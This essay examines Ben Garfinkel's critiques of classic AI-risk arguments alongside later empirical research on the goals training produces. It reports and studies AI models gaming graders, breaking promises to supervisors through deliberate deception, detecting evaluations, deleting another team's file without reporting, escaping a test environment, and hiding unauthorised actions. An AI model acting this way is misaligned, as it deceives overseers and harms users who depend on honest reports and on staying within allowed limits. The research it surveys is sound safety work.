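Most of this work was not a response to the podcast. Christiano and Hubinger published before its release, and views had been changing for some time. Garfinkel thought in 2020 that many people in the effective altruism community, himself included, had grown more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. Another participant in the same thread remembered people, including staff at leading organisations, saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Garfinkel also credited Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace with good critiques written more than a decade earlier.

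Carlsmith's report has a clearer link to Garfinkel. Carlsmith wanted to respond to objections and reframings that had appeared since the early work, and he named Garfinkel as one of half a dozen examples.

Tom Adamczewski had discussed the change in a 2019 essay, *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*. Garfinkel worried about "justification drift", in which people keep a conclusion while the reasons they give for it change. People who already believe the conclusion may look for arguments that support it and examine them less carefully than a newcomer would. The timing also puzzled him. A 2018 post by Christiano against a sudden takeoff had changed many minds, but Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. He concluded that the community must have made a reasoning mistake somewhere, though it might still have been right to put so much effort into AI.

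Carlsmith answered that he saw drift in some places, but that the basic idea had stayed much the same: powerful artificial agents with bad objectives might have reason to disempower humans. He had never regarded sudden emergence as essential to this. Arguments can also improve, as in Martin's comparison with a young science. Garfinkel had allowed for this on the podcast, where he compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with a gap that someone might yet fill. Drift is therefore a reason to assess the new arguments on their own merits, but it is only weak evidence about whether they are sound.

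### Garfinkel's views after 2020

Garfinkel wrote his review as answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and Carlsmith added replies. Garfinkel found Carlsmith's report much clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but its treatment of instrumental convergence convinced him least. He accepted that most possible goals favour seizing power. The report made a different claim, that if one of the AI systems it considers misbehaves at all because of its objectives, it will probably also seek power in some situations.

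Garfinkel's counterexample was a system whose trainers penalise anything close to violence and walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building, it walks through fire exits but still hurts nobody. Carlsmith found the example useful and agreed that it was "a lot less clear" why this kind of fault would lead to power-seeking.

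Another example was a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Nearly every possible goal about where the car goes requires starting the engine, yet a trainer who penalises starting can easily teach the car to stay still. Giving the car a thousand times as many speeds would make starting even more useful for most goals without making the training any harder. (The car can't plan, and Garfinkel acknowledged that planning might change the picture.)

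Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about the analogy between human evolution and AI training. Garfinkel found it only a little worrying. He argued that violence was often advantageous in human prehistory, yet most people still refuse to consider some violent acts, however useful, and nobody would reward an AI for an opportunistic murder. Carlsmith agreed that training might give AI systems a similar aversion and counted this among his main sources of optimism, but he questioned whether it would hold as systems became more capable. A system that had learned not to murder might freeze people instead. Developers also cannot simply penalise all behaviour that resembles seeking power, because they want AI systems to do some of it, such as acquiring useful information.

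Deception was the harder issue. Garfinkel argued that for human feedback to turn a harmless assistant into a would-be conqueror, people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour for a long time. Carlsmith was more concerned that they would reward behaviour that looked good but came from a plan to gain power later. Garfinkel had some sympathy with this concern, and wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy that a system that improves by trial and error in the open would make clumsy attempts that people could see, while one that plans inside a simulation nobody can interpret might not.

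Carlsmith later called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report, and cited Garfinkel's review among the criticisms that had made this clearer to him. He no longer saw a clean argument for expecting systems that could not take over very easily to try, only a list of difficulties. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney, another of the reviewers, came to a compatible conclusion: the claim that power is useful for most goals contains some truth but may have limited predictive value.

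By May 2023 Garfinkel was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he again accepted the orthogonality thesis and saw "a big gap" between claims about most possible systems and claims about the systems people will make. He didn't think the gap was impossible to close, and he said others had made progress in closing it since the early writing.

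He had also developed his answer on evolution. Most people would refuse $10 to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands, even in secret, although such killings can hardly ever have reduced their ancestors' reproductive success. Their aversion to violence extends beyond the situations that produced it, and he hoped that consistent penalties in training would give an AI an aversion that generalized at least as well. But he also thought AI systems might end up with strange desires and weaker inhibitions than their trainers intended, because some people lack the aversion to violence, and others care about the welfare of digital minds in distant galaxies billions of years from now, which nobody would have predicted from the conditions in which humans evolved.

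When the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea asked for a number, Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. In 2020 he had said 0.1% to 1%. He considered several other harms more likely, including damage to democracy once human labour loses its value. He would still give priority to catastrophes from unsafe systems, because he could see how more safety research, more auditing and less hurried releases might prevent them.

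## What trained models show about the goals that training produces

When Garfinkel recorded the podcast in about 2019, he had little to draw on except game-playing programs and hypothetical robots. Developers have since trained language models that write software and carry out long tasks as agents, and researchers have tested what these models do when the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended behaviour. The results bear on entanglement and on his two conditions for disaster, which are that promising training methods keep producing very bad goals and that nobody notices. Nearly all the tests measure behaviour, so this section uses "goal" roughly as Garfinkel did, to mean something it is useful to think of a system as trying to do.

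### Intended goals and rewarded behaviour

In everyday use, language models behave very differently from the paperclip maximiser. Garfinkel expected developers to need methods for learning what people want before they could sell anything very useful, and current models mostly do interpret instructions as people intend them. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes a conversation from an OpenAI data set in which a director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Brighter lights require new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of jobs. A system with brightness as its only goal would have updated all 620, but the example answer advises against updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances. It suggests finding a way to avoid the firmware update or, failing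 that, updating a few robots that are charging and stopping if any of them fails to restart.

OpenAI's models have improved at this sort of judgement, with scores on its tests rising from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Corrigibility, or staying open to correction by people, was still a relative weakness of recent models. The tests cover conversation, so they don't show how a model would behave if it had much more power than the people it was advising.

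Bostrom worried that a superintelligence would understand such a request but pursue something else. A well-known experiment with a game-playing agent shows one simple way training can produce the wrong aim. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. During training, this looked the same as pursuing the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They note that such agents often show unintended goals in new settings, and that researchers still lack a principled way to predict how an agent's training history will affect its behaviour there.

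A language model can also learn to seek high scores from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates its answers, instead of the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

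The researchers therefore made the grader and the developers disagree. They took a saved copy of a model and trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, which described a grader that prefers one thing and developers who prefer the opposite. They gave a second copy documents with the preferences swapped. For a behaviour *f*, the measure is:

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the developers don't) − (rate of *f* when the developers prefer *f* and the grader doesn't)

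A positive gap means that the model's answers favor the grader's side. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to treat such a prompt as a likely test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. They began with arbitrary choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

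They then tested a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version describes its plan in its reasoning as "explicit deception" and then carries it out, which is a small case of what worried Bostrom.

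The late version was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader wanted honesty cut the rate to 9%. Someone who shares Garfinkel's outlook can say that the model had no fixed attachment to lying and did what it thought would be rewarded, which leaves developers with the hard but ordinary job of rewarding the right things. Someone more worried can reply that this kind of honesty may disappear when the model thinks that nobody is grading it.

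OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so they are not the model that the public used. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports that the growth in the gap was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. To check their method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the developers. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The measure also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and only the second would be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense.

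In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) ran a version of the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. One small replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

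### Which traits training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to provide a common way to test arguments that people had so far made only in words. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy mathematical model in which even a very rare habit of thinking about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough.

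This is a reason to doubt that broader training will fix narrow mistakes. If the coin sometimes lies on the left, an agent that always runs right loses reward, and training can correct it. But a model that pursues whatever the grader rewards adapts to each new environment and keeps scoring well, so broader training may not correct it.

The reasoning resembles the theory of natural selection, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from it. Under the Price equation, a trait spreads according to its covariance with success. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is

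*p*(1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the share of answers with the trait and *d* is the extra reward that those answers earn on average. To take an illustrative case, if *d* is the same for both, a trait found in 1% of answers starts to spread about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A trait that never occurs cannot spread at all. In a simulation that used one reward function throughout, traits that happened to go with high reward became more common and traits that went with low reward became rarer, much as the equation predicted.

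In this equation, the spread of a trait depends on how common it is at the start and how much reward it brings, not on the number of possible goals. Both factors depend on the particular training process. Garfinkel thought a forecast needed this kind of information and that a counting argument left it out. This doesn't support his optimism, though, since a bad trait that brings high reward will spread too.

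Some evidence from larger systems suggests that such forecasts can work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes behaviours that were present before reinforcement learning but could become much more or less frequent during it. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward function gave better predictions than the starting frequency alone. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. But developers can only make such predictions for behaviours they know to measure, and the goals that worry people most may not be among them.

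### Cheating rates

Some unintended behaviour starts with faults in the training environment. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately built into four games, although nobody had told them to.

How often this happens varies widely among finished products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),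 a news report in Ukrainian, includes further results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But rates among Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the difference is not only between companies. All these systems are large language models that act as agents, but that fact alone predicts very poorly how often any one of them cheats. This supports Garfinkel's point that the details of development matter, and the lowest rates suggest that developers can make cheating rare. However, these rates measure behaviour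 in a test, where a model could score well because it has better aims or because it is better at recognising when someone is checking.

### Changing the goals of a capable model

Wei Dai had offered GPT-3 as an example of a system that became capable before anyone chose its goal. Later experiments tested something close to this by changing the behavior of models that were already capable.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the code's author did not disclose to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a control experiment, the users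 in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The effect therefore apparently depended on what writing the code implied about the writer. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite further studies in which models that learned some narrow form of misbehaviour became deceptive or sabotaged safety research.

These results show that training can change a model's goals, in Garfinkel's loose sense, after the model has become capable. GPT-4o could already write fluent English and give advice before it was trained on the 6,000 examples, and the new training changed what it used those abilities for. Garfinkel had allowed for exceptions such as Deep Blue, but emergent misalignment is a stronger exception because it involves a trained system, the kind in which he had expected entanglement to hold.

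However, the new conduct probably drew on what the model had already learned. One proposed explanation is that narrow training of this kind selects a harmful persona, a character the model could already imitate, which then shapes its behaviour in many areas. On this explanation, the original training supplied both the ability and the character, and the later training made the character more prominent. The goals easiest to bring out would then be those of characters that people write about. These are far fewer than the goals Bostrom considered possible, although they include some very nasty ones.

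The experiment shows that one behavior can be hard to change without changing others, which is a separate matter from whether goals and capabilities are entangled. It does not show a machine competently pursuing a new final goal. Even on the selected questions, most answers were not misaligned, and the researchers had deliberately chosen bad training data.

Good conduct can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone, the changed model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and related behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and the declines on three. When the special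 data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspected that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. A reward-seeking model might do well on many of these tests by giving the answers it expects a grader to like, so better scores are only partial evidence of better goals.

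In the classic picture, developers must get a system's goals right before it becomes capable. That deadline is less urgent if they can easily correct the goals afterward, but someone else might undo the correction just as easily. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both of their models to give bad medical answers and found that the one with the special data kept more of its good behavior, though they could not yet isolate the reason.

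The o3 experiment is a clearer example of entanglement. As OpenAI trained the model to be more capable, the model also became more likely to follow the grader. That supports Garfinkel's view of how goals form, but it also fits Wei Dai's objection that entanglement could make things worse.

### Whether people notice mild failures first

Garfinkel expected that AI systems would try to deceive people before they were good at it, and that people would notice. So far, people have noticed many cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.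 In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and took steps to hide what it was doing.

Some failures have gone beyond the test. In July 2026, InternetUA reports, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described agents that took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. These failures were more serious than a coding agent tampering with a unit test, but they fell far short of a catastrophe, and people found out about them.

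Researchers have also spotted at least one possible component of deception before it caused any harm. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed a model reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its later training. A system would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour in training in order to keep its goals. In the examples they found, the model's reasoning seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted.

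All this fits Garfinkel's forecast, but the evidence includes only failures that people noticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems appear to be weakening, so more failures may go unnoticed. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that some Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, can recognise an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, which is the central problem in the treacherous turn.

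Evaluators can do more than watch what a model does. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, built a tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Evaluators could detect these signs only with a special tool, whereas they could notice the clumsy attempts that Garfinkel had in mind without one.

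Developers also have to be able to fix the misbehaviour they notice. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in that situation. The model would then score better without changing its reasons for behaving well. Meanwhile, developers keep expanding the kind of training that seems to have strengthened reward-seeking in o3.

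People worried about AI risk do not claim that present models are already the coherent power-seekers of the classic argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls today's misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like a drive to score well in training and tests. Someone with Garfinkel's outlook can reply that the fault is mild and that people found it early, while the systems were still weak enough to study. It is uncertain how far either reading applies to stronger systems. Apollo Research explained in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that it was prioritising research on how trends in training shape behaviour, because tests of present models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".
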